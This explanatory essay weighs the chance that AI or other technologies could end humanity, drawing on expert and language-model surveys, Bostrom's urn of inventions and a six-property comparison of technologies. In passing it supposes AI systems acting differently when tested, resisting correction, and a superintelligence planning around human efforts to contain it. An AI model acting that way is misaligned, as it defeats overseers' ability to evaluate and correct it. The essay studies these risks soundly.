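In 1942, while American physicists were planning the atomic bomb, Edward Teller suggested that it might set fire to the air. The explosion would be hot enough to make some nitrogen nuclei fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to make neighbouring nuclei fuse, the reaction could spread around the world and kill everyone.

No earlier explosive had ignited the atmosphere, but none had come close to the temperature of an atomic bomb, so their record could not settle whether a bomb would. Hans Bethe soon calculated that ignition was extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave a fuller argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report from 1946, the year after the first nuclear test.

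The physicists compared how fast a region of burning air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy through radiation from its hot electrons. The fire could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. Nobody had measured well how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed a rate much higher than they thought realistic. Even then, they calculated that the losses would be greater at every temperature.

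The ratio of energy losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell to only about 1.6 at its lowest. But only bombs far larger than any then planned could have heated enough air to the temperature at which this happened. The comparison also left out a further kind of energy loss, which would have widened the margin. The report still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and the experimental data were poor.

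This caution was reasonable. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, because they had wrongly expected one form of lithium in the fuel to contribute very little. The nitrogen calculation was convincing despite the risk of such errors, because its result was safe even under assumptions that exaggerated the danger.

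Nobody can yet do the same for AI. The physicists had an exact condition for disaster and could measure both sides of it in the same unit. The nearest equivalent for AI is the gap between what machines can do and what people can control, which has no unit of measurement. Researchers have not measured the return to AI research well enough to say whether r is above 1. They also have no theory to predict which goals a machine will acquire in training, or whether it will keep them as it becomes more capable.

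Pessimistic assumptions don't help with AI as they did with nitrogen, either. Nitrogen was safe even in the worst case, but anyone who assumes an AI with hostile goals and unlimited ability has already assumed the disaster. Nitrogen also behaves the same whatever people believe about it, whereas machines may act differently when tested and people may change their plans when they see a threat.

Researchers can calculate some parts of the problem, such as the effects of a nuclear war or the electricity that a given number of machines would need. These results can rule out particular routes to extinction, but the overall probability depends on the parts that nobody can calculate.

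### What surveys have found

Without a useful record or a calculation, people often turn to expert opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The 1,321 who answered one version of the main question estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 percent.

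A minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, so researchers disagreed far more than the median alone shows. The question also set no date and combined extinction with disempowerment. A researcher who answered 5 percent might have considered extinction almost impossible and worried only about losing control.

Some experts objected to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined an invitation to take part after reading it. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of the questions took the perspective of people who already believed in the danger.

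Grace responds to such concerns in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team invited about 20,000 researchers to take part, without mentioning risk in the invitation, and 15 percent answered. Researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people also gave a median of 5 percent. This makes it unlikely that the figure was so high only because worried researchers were keener to take part. But it means that part of the support for 5 percent comes from people who had hardly considered the question. Grace says people should treat the answers as rough estimates.

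Estimates can differ greatly between groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to a discussion at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer to a slightly altered version of the same question was around 50 percent. People who choose to attend such a discussion are probably more worried about the subject than most researchers are.

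Experts also revise their views quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI researchers' median estimate of when human-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. It adds that rewording a question can substantially change the answers.

The 2023 survey is old by the standards of AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a newer one, from May and June 2026, about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Forecasters considered a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

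| Catastrophe by | Experts' median if progress is slow | Experts' median if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts' answers depend heavily on how fast AI improves. Someone who gives the two scenarios even odds and ignores everything in between would put the risk by 2100 at 6 percent. Optimists and pessimists in the survey agreed that fast progress is more dangerous, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would first frighten governments into acting.

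These figures are not probabilities of extinction, because a disaster that killed 10 percent of humanity would leave more than 7 billion people alive.

Researchers can be both worried and hopeful about AI. The publication Cybernews ran a smaller poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports. About 64 percent found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but 48.5 percent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly good or very good.

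### Ten percent and zero

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he added that researchers did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and that the risk from the models available then was low.

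A summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says "this decade" instead of the next ten years, which makes the claim much bolder by moving the deadline from 2036 to around 2030.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, called predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense". He said there was "zero chance" that AI would end the world by 2030, the Financial Express column reports. Hubinger and Huang clearly disagree, but their numbers do not contradict each other, because someone could see zero chance by 2030 and a 10 percent chance by 2036.

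Both men know a great deal about AI, and both have a professional stake in the debate. Nvidia profits when companies build more powerful systems, and Anthropic employs Hubinger to make such systems safe. These interests do not show that either man is wrong, but they are a reason to look for independent evidence.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate" the odds, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). But he thought 10 percent was not an unreasonable estimate.

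Language models give the same figure. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the question from the 2023 survey. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the researchers' answers. In 88 percent of answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

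This agreement adds little evidence because the models learned from what people have written, probably including the surveys. 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Counting their answers as 241 new opinions would count the same human opinions again. As Kauk warns, the models may convey a consensus that does not exist among people.

More expensive models gave higher estimates, which is harder to explain as simple repetition. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7 percent at the lowest price to 13.2 percent at the highest. More expensive models are usually more capable, so they might reason better about the danger, or they might just have been trained differently and on different texts. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its best estimate but raised the upper end of its range.

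Several estimates give a 10 percent chance, but of different things. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports another, from a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts gave a 10 percent chance of more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years unless people introduce more safeguards.

| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
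|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | Median 5% |
| Language models in 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | Median 10% |
| Forecasting panel's experts, if progress is rapid | More than 10% of people killed | By 2100 | Median 10% |
| MIT study's experts, without more safeguards | Over a million deaths or $100 billion lost | Five years | 10% |
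| Hubinger | All humans killed | Ten years | Above 10% |
| Huang | End of the world | By 2030 | Zero |

A $100 billion loss is a bad year for the insurance industry and has almost nothing in common with the death of every human, so the repeated figure is not a sign that experts are converging.

### Whether the estimates have a foundation

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on such numbers. They write that a sound probability can come from a record of similar events or from a precise model. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of similar crashes, and a poker player can calculate the chance of a hand from the composition of the deck. Extinction by AI, they argue, has no useful set of comparable events and no precise model, so estimates of its probability are personal judgements, which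 can differ by orders of magnitude.

In a separate essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that by the time concrete evidence exists, it may be too late to act. But governments have to set priorities, and they spend little time worrying about an alien invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that putting a number on speculation makes it look like a measurement.

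Nobody can check these forecasts against results in the usual way. If one person puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent and another at 0.05 percent, both expect humanity to survive, so its survival would barely favour one forecast over the other. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to compare them. Forecasters can build a track record on smaller events, though skill at predicting those may not carry over to extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about one such event, an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median expert put the chance at 62 percent by 2050.

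Grace gives two reasons to collect the estimates anyway. First, the estimates disprove the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried. Second, people cannot avoid guessing, because a government that decides whether to speed up a technology or regulate it must assume something about how dangerous it is.

The estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 5 and 10 percent to decide a policy by itself, and a calculation that depends on the exact figure deserves little trust. But Huang's estimate of zero is not based on a reference class or a precise model either, and a policy that ignores the danger relies on an estimate close to his.

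### Which premises divide people

People who give very different estimates might disagree about facts, about how the world works, or about what is valuable. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of such disagreements in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which has featured many AI researchers and executives. They used language models to break guests' remarks into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated premises. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the points where each pair diverged.

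They counted only root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. They compared each share with the one they would expect if people disagreed about every kind of premise equally often.

| Kind of premise | Expected share | Actual share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes: what leads to what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts: what will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
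| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values: what is desirable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements are about causes and forecasts. Pessimists most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for people, or that technology would outpace human oversight. Optimists most often argued that there is no credible near-term route to superintelligence. Other optimists argued that AI lacks the drives evolution gave animals, because people design it.

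The sample consists of guests on one podcast, and what people say in an interview may not be their real reason for a belief. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented, but their check covered only the first stage of the analysis. Values may also matter more among people who are less technical than these guests. Still, Koçak and colleagues point out that an earlier project also found that opposing experts, who spent months discussing their differences, disagreed more about causal models and forecasts than about morals.

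The AI pioneer Yann LeCun argues inductively that people will develop countermeasures to AI because they have done so after every technological breakthrough. He expects AI to improve gradually, and he thinks personal AI assistants will block manipulation by hostile systems much as a filter blocks spam. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies that people can recover from ordinary security failures but not from extinction. He compares controlling a superintelligence permanently to writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.

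Both men consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether machines will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain a dangerous one, and whether a history of recoverable failures can help us judge the risk of a final one. Researchers can gather evidence on the first two while machines are still weak enough to correct. More history of the same kind will not settle the third, because it will include only failures that people survived.

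## What makes one technology able to end humanity when others cannot

A long record of harmless technologies is reassuring about a new one only if it shares what made the others harmless. Writers on catastrophe have repeatedly suggested six properties that might separate a few dangerous technologies from the rest: worldwide reach, a self-sustaining process, irreversibility, availability to small groups, an advantage of offence over defence, and a speed too great for society to respond.

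### Six properties

A technology has worldwide reach if it can harm people everywhere, including those who never use it and live far from anyone who does. Fossil fuels clearly do, because the carbon dioxide from burning them mixes into the whole atmosphere. Nuclear weapons are harder to classify, because their blast and heat would leave most of the Earth's surface untouched, but smoke from burning cities might block sunlight and ruin harvests on every continent.

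A self-sustaining process continues or grows without further human effort, taking what it needs from its surroundings. A contagious disease does this by using the bodies of the people it infects. The "I love you" computer virus of 2000 is a borderline example because it copied itself around the world, but only when people opened an email that looked like a love letter.

Harm counts as irreversible here if people cannot recover from it and try again with what they have learned. If the first atomic bomb had ignited the atmosphere, as Teller feared, nobody would have survived to design a safer one. Climate change is a less clear case. Extinct species will not return, and much of the carbon dioxide will stay in the air for centuries, but people can still switch fuels and learn from the damage.

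A technology is available to small groups if a few people with ordinary money and training can use it to do its worst damage. Anyone can do the worst damage a knife can do. For biological weapons, the cult Aum Shinrikyo provides mixed evidence. According to *Extinction of the human species*, it tried to turn anthrax into a weapon, but its only successful attacks were local ones with a nerve agent. The cult also had several thousand members, so it was not a small group.

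Offence has the advantage if causing harm takes fewer resources than preventing it. Long-range nuclear missiles are the standard example, since a shield that stopped 95 percent of 1,000 warheads would still let 50 through. In computer security the balance is uncertain. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, but defenders can search for flaws with the same tools, and one repair can protect every copy of a program.

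Society responds too late to a harm if it becomes unstoppable before people can notice it, agree on what to do and do it. A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, which gives a president minutes to decide. This can also happen with a slow harm such as climate change, which takes decades, because governments have taken decades to respond.

All six properties depend partly on the world in which people use the technology. Nielsen points out that the same germ could devastate one population but not harm another that was already immune. The order of invention also matters, because long-range missiles would have been much less threatening if a working shield against them had come first.

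### Joy's case for a new kind of danger

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) called for giving up some research because certain new technologies threaten people in a way that even nuclear weapons do not. Joy named genetic engineering, robotics, and nanotechnology, which would build objects molecule by molecule. He argued that they differ from earlier weapons because they can copy themselves and because people need only knowledge to use them.

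Joy wrote that a bomb explodes once, "but one bot can become many". In an invented example, a factory that makes 1,000 machines an hour would make 40,000 in 40 hours. A single machine that copied itself every hour, and whose copies did the same, would have more than a trillion descendants in that time. Someone who released it by accident would have to find and destroy nearly all of them, since any survivor could start the process again.

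Joy's most destructive example came from the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, who had imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that would out-compete real ones and reduce all life to dust within days. Specialists called this the "gray goo problem". Joy thought engineers would probably be able to build assemblers, the molecular machines it would require, within twenty years, but no one had built one by 2020.

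Joy also expected that individuals or small groups would be able to misuse the new technologies. Building a nuclear weapon required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons usually required large programmes. Misusing the new technologies would not require large facilities or rare materials, and anyone could copy the knowledge involved. Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He added that governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit, so they would spread through ordinary trade.

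Joy also doubted that defences would help. Drexler had proposed an artificial immune system to protect living things from runaway machines. Joy replied that it might attack the living things instead, as a human immune system sometimes attacks the body.

Self-replication was less new than Joy suggested. Germs copy themselves, and governments had built biological weapons decades before he wrote. By his own account, the need for large programmes had limited those weapons. The new danger is therefore self-replication combined with easy access. This describes genetic engineering better than robotics, because building a robot takes motors, chips and a factory as well as knowledge.

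### Why replication has limits

In the best-known reply, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) accepted that the technologies were dangerous but thought Joy had looked at them in isolation. They called this mistake "tunnel vision" and illustrated it with a 1940 forecast by R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology. Langer predicted that families would soon heat and light their homes with a household supply of uranium. A nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power the car, though people would make most journeys by family rocket. Langer admitted that nobody had yet worked out any of this, but thought that only details remained.

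Engineers ran into problems that Langer had not foreseen, and protesters, regulators and rival energy companies affected what the engineers built. Experts who knew much more than Langer made similar mistakes. In 1974 some predicted that the United States would have 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100.

Brown and Duguid made the same complaint about self-replication, which always depends on the environment. An invasive seaweed was spreading along the coasts of France and California only because it had found suitable water and no predators. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys what it needs to spread. They quoted the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, who said artificial replicators work only in carefully controlled surroundings.

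The imaginary machine that doubles every hour faces the same problem. If each copy weighed one gram, the machines would weigh over a million tonnes after 40 hours, and the next doubling would require another million tonnes of the right materials within an hour. The economist Thomas Malthus overlooked changes in conditions when he argued in the eighteenth century that population would outgrow food. His reasoning implied that the population would be 256 times as large by 2000, but it grew about sixfold because people had smaller families, and farmers grew far more food to keep up.

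This is a strong objection to grey goo made of delicate machines that need purified ingredients. It is weaker against living things, which evolution has equipped to find food in soil, water and other bodies. Deadliness also does little to slow the spread of a disease that kills people only after they have infected others. Nielsen argues that something like grey goo has happened at least twice, first when life began and spread, and again when microbes filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life then on Earth. These cases show that replicators can transform a planet, but the changes took immense periods of time rather than days.

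Brown and Duguid also expected society to fight back. Unlike seaweeds facing an invader, people can organise to set up quarantines, warn one another and change their habits. Genetically modified crops seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, until protests, boycotts and regulation forced companies to retreat. The internet spreads repairs for computer viruses as well as the viruses themselves. Brown and Duguid hoped that people would listen to Joy and so prove him wrong.

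But social responses take time, and people had time to respond to modified crops because a bad harvest threatened nobody's survival. Brown and Duguid also underestimated how quickly AI would progress. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old, and cited experts at a conference in 2000 who put the chance of robots displacing people at zero. Machines now hold long conversations and do much of the research at AI companies. Technologies can take longer to arrive than enthusiasts expect, as household nuclear power has, or arrive long before sceptics think possible.

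### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Joy and his critics argued about particular technologies, while Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asked whether any possible technology would be fatal by default. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have not yet drawn a black ball because they have been lucky, not because they have been careful.

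A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead discovered how to make one from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Anyone who explained why the discovery had to stay secret would spread it further. Governments could not remove such common materials, and cities would burn until hardly anybody could live in one. People would be the same as they are now, and the only difference would be a fact of physics that nobody could have known in advance.

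Stated exactly, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of a "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, which Bostrom thinks describes the world today, has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
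- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, mostly self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The death of 15 percent, about 1.2 billion people, would be the worst disaster in history, but nearly 7 billion would survive, so the hypothesis could be true even if no technology could end humanity. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

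He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few who want it can cause it | "Easy nukes" |
| 2a | Powerful states or organisations gain by causing mass destruction | "Safe first strike", in which whoever attacks first survives |
| 2b | Many people gain from an action that does slight harm, and the harm adds up | "Worse global warming", with a rise of 15 or 20°C |
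| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it in good faith | "Surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment destroys the planet |

Type 1 depends on how many people can use a technology, how many of them are willing, and how much damage each can do. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to destroy a city whatever the punishment. One in a million would be 8,000 people worldwide. If all of them had the means, each would need to kill 150,000 people to reach 1.2 billion deaths. If only 1,000 specialists had the means, there would be about a 1 in 1,000 chance that even one was willing, but one might be enough if a single use could kill billions. So a technology can be fatal if it is extremely easy to use or extremely destructive, and the easier it is to use, the less destructive each use has to be.

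Bostrom shows that reducing the number of people willing to cause devastation would help little. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take with a weapon that doesn't yet exist. If the number is between one and a million, and each tenfold range, such as 10 to 100, is equally likely, then cutting the number of willing people from 8,000 to 4,000 would lower the chance that there are enough of them from 65 percent to 60 percent.

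A Type 2a danger can arise even if nobody wants destruction. During the Cold War, submarines carrying nuclear missiles made each superpower confident that it could strike back after an attack, so neither gained by attacking first. If submarines had been easy to find, fear alone might have started a war. A Type 2b danger comes from undramatic actions by many people. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent of income might tempt half the world's population into a harmful habit.

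Type 0 covers only cases where people misjudge the danger, so they would go ahead even if they cooperated perfectly. If a government knew that a test had a 1 percent chance of destroying the world but ran it anyway to beat an enemy, Bostrom would classify that as Type 2a, since better cooperation could have prevented it.

### What critics say about the urn

The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the metaphor makes invention look like a lottery. He notes that luck is hard to prove in science and suggests that researchers map possible technologies, and how each depends on others, to locate the black balls before anyone draws them. He compares this to the knowledge of a good mechanic, who does not know every one of a car's tens of thousands of parts but knows which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail.

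Bostrom partly agrees, since he says the balls might have textures that hint at their colour. A map would probably work best for technologies close to existing ones. It would have been much less useful in 1900 for predicting the atomic bomb, which depended on physics that nobody had yet discovered.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises the idea that how dangerous a technology is never changes. Just as a vaccine can make a germ less dangerous, a technology that would be fatal on its own may be harmless if its antidote already exists. The essay concludes that faster progress could make people safer. If an antidote takes 20 years of research after the dangerous invention, doubling the pace of all research cuts the period of danger to 10 years.

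A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objected that inventing an antidote does not by itself protect people. A weapon may need to be used only once, in one place, while a defence may have to work everywhere all the time. The essay's author replied that an antidote counts only if it is cheap and powerful enough to cancel the danger. This answers the objection but requires a much stronger assumption, that every danger has such an antidote, and no law of nature guarantees that.

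The economist Robin Hanson asked for evidence that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he wrote that he had never seen a data series in which small groups became steadily more destructive. He cited the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also cited Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, who had found that the theoretical deadliness of weapons rose enormously up to the hydrogen bomb, but that an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally deadly per dollar. The heavier weapons also needed large teams.

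Hanson's point is good evidence against the idea that individuals have been gaining destructive power year by year, but it is less informative about sudden discoveries. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima was more than a thousand times as powerful as the largest conventional bomb of the war, and nobody would have predicted it from any trend in conventional bombs.

Critics also worry about Bostrom's remedies, which include far more surveillance and much stronger world government. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that states have come closest to causing devastation on the scale he describes. The Mongol conquests, for example, may have killed more than a tenth of the world's people. Bostrom says he is giving one reason for such measures, to be weighed against others. The danger could be real even if these measures would be worse.

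### Recipes for ruin, and who holds the power

Nielsen's "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple procedures with which a few people could do catastrophic damage, correspond closely to Bostrom's Type 1. Some might be "dominant", meaning extremely hard to defend against no matter what else people had invented. A cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth would be dominant, though Nielsen considers it implausible, and he thinks easily made grey goo might be too. The hope that every danger has an antidote would fail for a dominant recipe, because the only protection would be never to discover it.

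Nobody knows whether the laws of nature make dominant recipes possible. Nielsen suspects that people's guesses depend on their training, because physicists and chemists have seen how much can remain hidden in the material world, while economists have seen how scarcity and cost limit what people can do.

He also argues that how much power a superintelligence confers matters more than whether a human operates it, since a doomsday cult could still use an obedient one. For the same reason, some proposed defences could backfire. Brain-enhancing technologies might help people resist rogue machines, but they would also give more power to people who wanted to do harm.

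The odds still depend greatly on who holds the power. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. If nine million people had the same weapons, cities would probably soon be destroyed. Nielsen observes that violence between individuals has fallen over the past four centuries, even as technology gave each person more power. He mentions a common explanation, that people became better at cooperating and built institutions that kept one another safe. That history suggests power is dangerous mainly when it grows faster than the ability to restrain its use.

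### Eight technologies compared

The table scores eight technologies by the worst harm each could plausibly do to humanity as a whole. "Disputed" means that informed people disagree or that the answer depends on something nobody knows. Fossil fuels include car exhaust. Nobody has built a superintelligence or the kind of self-replicating nanomachines Joy feared, so their scores assume they would work roughly as worried writers describe.

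| Technology | Worldwide reach | Self-sustaining | Irreversible | Small groups | Favours offence | Outruns response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Printing press | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Motor car | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Nuclear weapons | Disputed | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fossil fuels | Yes | Disputed | Partly | No | Partly | Disputed |
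| Engineered pathogen | Partly | Yes | Partly | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Self-replicating nanomachines | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Superintelligence | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Disputed | Disputed |

Fire and cars give attackers only a partial advantage. One person can start a fire or drive into a crowd more easily than others can prevent it, but firebreaks and barriers limit the damage. The printing press can spread a deadly idea around the world, and readers can keep spreading it without the printer. But anyone can print a reply, and people have to read the idea and act on it before it hurts anybody. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, notes that the press helped set off the Reformation but spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt over decades.

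How widely a nuclear war would cause harm depends on how much smoke it produces and how far that smoke spreads. *Extinction of the human species* cites one estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, with famine following the loss of sunlight. It also cites a prediction that much less soot would form and spread, with milder effects. Even under the higher estimate, around 3 billion people would survive, so nuclear weapons score only "partly" on irreversibility.

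The danger from fossil fuels depends on whether warming could cause further warming, for example by thawing soil that may release methane. In one model, certain low clouds broke up when carbon dioxide reached about three times its present level, adding another 8°C, though this result is uncertain. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill reviewed the evidence and judged the direct risk of extinction very low, while other researchers call the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". Nobody burns fossil fuels as an attack, so they favour offence only in the loose sense that burning coal is cheaper than removing its carbon dioxide from the air.

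A pathogen could spread across the world but would struggle to infect communities that cut themselves off. Epidemics after the arrival of Europeans killed an estimated 90 percent of the indigenous population of the Americas, yet many of those peoples survived. "Mirror bacteria", which would be made from mirror images of the molecules in existing life, might reach further. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards them. They feared that such bacteria would escape both predators and immune systems, and infect plants and animals as well as people.

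Experts disagree widely about how likely engineered diseases are to cause extinction. *Extinction of the human species* reports one judgement that the chance is "extremely low" and Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 over the coming century. Making dangerous germs takes less and less skill and money, but nobody knows whether a small group could make one far worse than anything in nature. Defenders usually need months to produce a vaccine for a new disease, but they far outnumber attackers and can use masks and clean air against almost any airborne germ.

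The danger from nanomachines depends almost entirely on whether they could survive and copy themselves outside a laboratory. If Merkle is right that they need controlled surroundings, their scores for reach, irreversibility and speed all change from "yes" to "no".

A superintelligence could copy itself onto other computers, but it would depend on people for chips and electricity until machines could run the whole supply chain. Only rich organisations can train the most capable systems. But Makrehchi points out that an AI model can spread cheaply once its developers release its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, whereas nuclear weapons always need rare materials. Whether a superintelligence would make attack easier than defence depends on how well other AI systems could protect people. Whether it would develop too fast for society to respond depends on how quickly each improvement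 led to the next.

### Whether any one property is enough

The six properties determine how far harm can go, so they matter only when a technology can do severe harm. None of them is itself a way of killing people or taking away their control. The common cold, for example, spreads worldwide, sustains itself and has survived every attempt to stop it, but it is mild. Adding up the scores would therefore be a mistake, since the printing press gets as many "yes" scores as nuclear weapons.

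No single property is enough to let a technology end humanity, even if the technology is harmful. Fossil fuels affect everyone, but slowly. Invasive seaweed replicates, but it threatens other seaweeds rather than people. A bullet travels too fast for anyone to react and a knife is easy for anyone to use, but neither threatens humanity as a whole. Missiles get past most defences but harm only the places they hit, unless their smoke spreads the harm further. A loss can also be irreversible but small, such as the burning of a single manuscript.

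Worldwide reach and irreversibility come closest to being necessary for a technology to end humanity. Extinction means that harm reaches nearly everyone, and every existential catastrophe is permanent by definition. But harm can become worldwide through many separate uses of a technology, as in Bostrom's example of easily made bombs, where hundreds of people each destroy a city. Calling a technology's harm worldwide and irreversible also partly repeats the claim that it could end humanity, without explaining how.

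The other four properties mainly explain how a technology could end humanity, and no single one is necessary. Runaway warming would not require a small group to be able to cause it, and a physics accident would not require an attacker. A nuclear war severe enough to kill everyone would not require weapons that copied themselves. People could lose control to machines slowly, by relying on them a little more each year. In all these cases, people fail to stop the harm because it is too fast, defence is too hard, too many people can cause it, or those who could stop it gain by carrying on.

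Joy's claim that self-replication sets the new technologies apart is therefore too strong. Self-replication still matters because it can give a technology several of the other properties. It lets a small group cause large-scale harm, lets that harm spread worldwide, and forces defenders to find every copy.

Brown and Duguid thought that the step from present dangers to the end of society might be more like going from a million to infinity than from one to a million. If so, a technology that could end humanity would differ in kind from one that could only kill a great many people. Bostrom's trade-off between ease and destructiveness suggests a difference of degree, since easier or more destructive weapons make devastation more likely.

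Both can be right, because a small difference in degree can produce a difference in kind. Suppose 1,000 people catch a disease. If each patient infects 0.9 others on average, only about five people will catch it in the 50th round of infection, and it will soon die out without intervention. If each infects 1.1 others, over 117,000 people will catch it in that round, and it will keep spreading until people intervene or it runs out of people to infect. Nuclear chain reactions have a similar threshold.

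Extinction also has a threshold, since a catastrophe that kills a slightly larger percentage of people than one humanity survives could leave too few to recover. The properties in the table vary by degree, and a technology can end humanity when their combined effect crosses such a threshold.

People can push a technology back below the threshold, as vaccination does by reducing the number of people each patient infects. Unlike fires, germs and nanomachines, a superintelligence that acted for itself could plan a way around those efforts.

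## Whether advanced AI is a tool or acts for itself

Almost any technology can do harm in the wrong hands. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig add in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, that AI brings a new problem because "the wrong hands might belong to the technology itself." People who think AI is unlike earlier technologies mention this difference more often than any other.

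If AI is a tool, its dangers depend on the people who use it. A nuclear missile cannot decide to launch itself, so the world can survive having thousands of them as long as a few governments choose not to launch them. An AI that can act for itself could do harm that nobody wanted, so considering only the people with bad intentions would underestimate the danger.

### Four tests of agency

An agent is something that acts for itself. Four questions help to separate agents from tools:

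1. Who sets the goal?
2. Who chooses the means?
3. Does the thing resist correction or find ways around it?
4. Can it act without a user?

Most things fall between a pure tool and a full agent. The user of a pure tool sets the goal and chooses the means, and the tool neither resists nor does anything by itself. A full agent sets its own goals, chooses how to reach them and carries on when others try to stop it.

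| | Who sets the goal | Who chooses the means | Resists or works around correction | Acts without a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | The user | The user | No | No |
| Thermostat | The user | Its makers, through a fixed rule | No | Yes |
| Autopilot | The pilot | Partly the autopilot | No, unless it malfunctions | Yes, for hours |
| Guard dog | Partly the owner, partly the dog | The dog | Sometimes | Yes |
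| Company | Its owners and managers | Its managers and staff | Often | Yes, but not without people |
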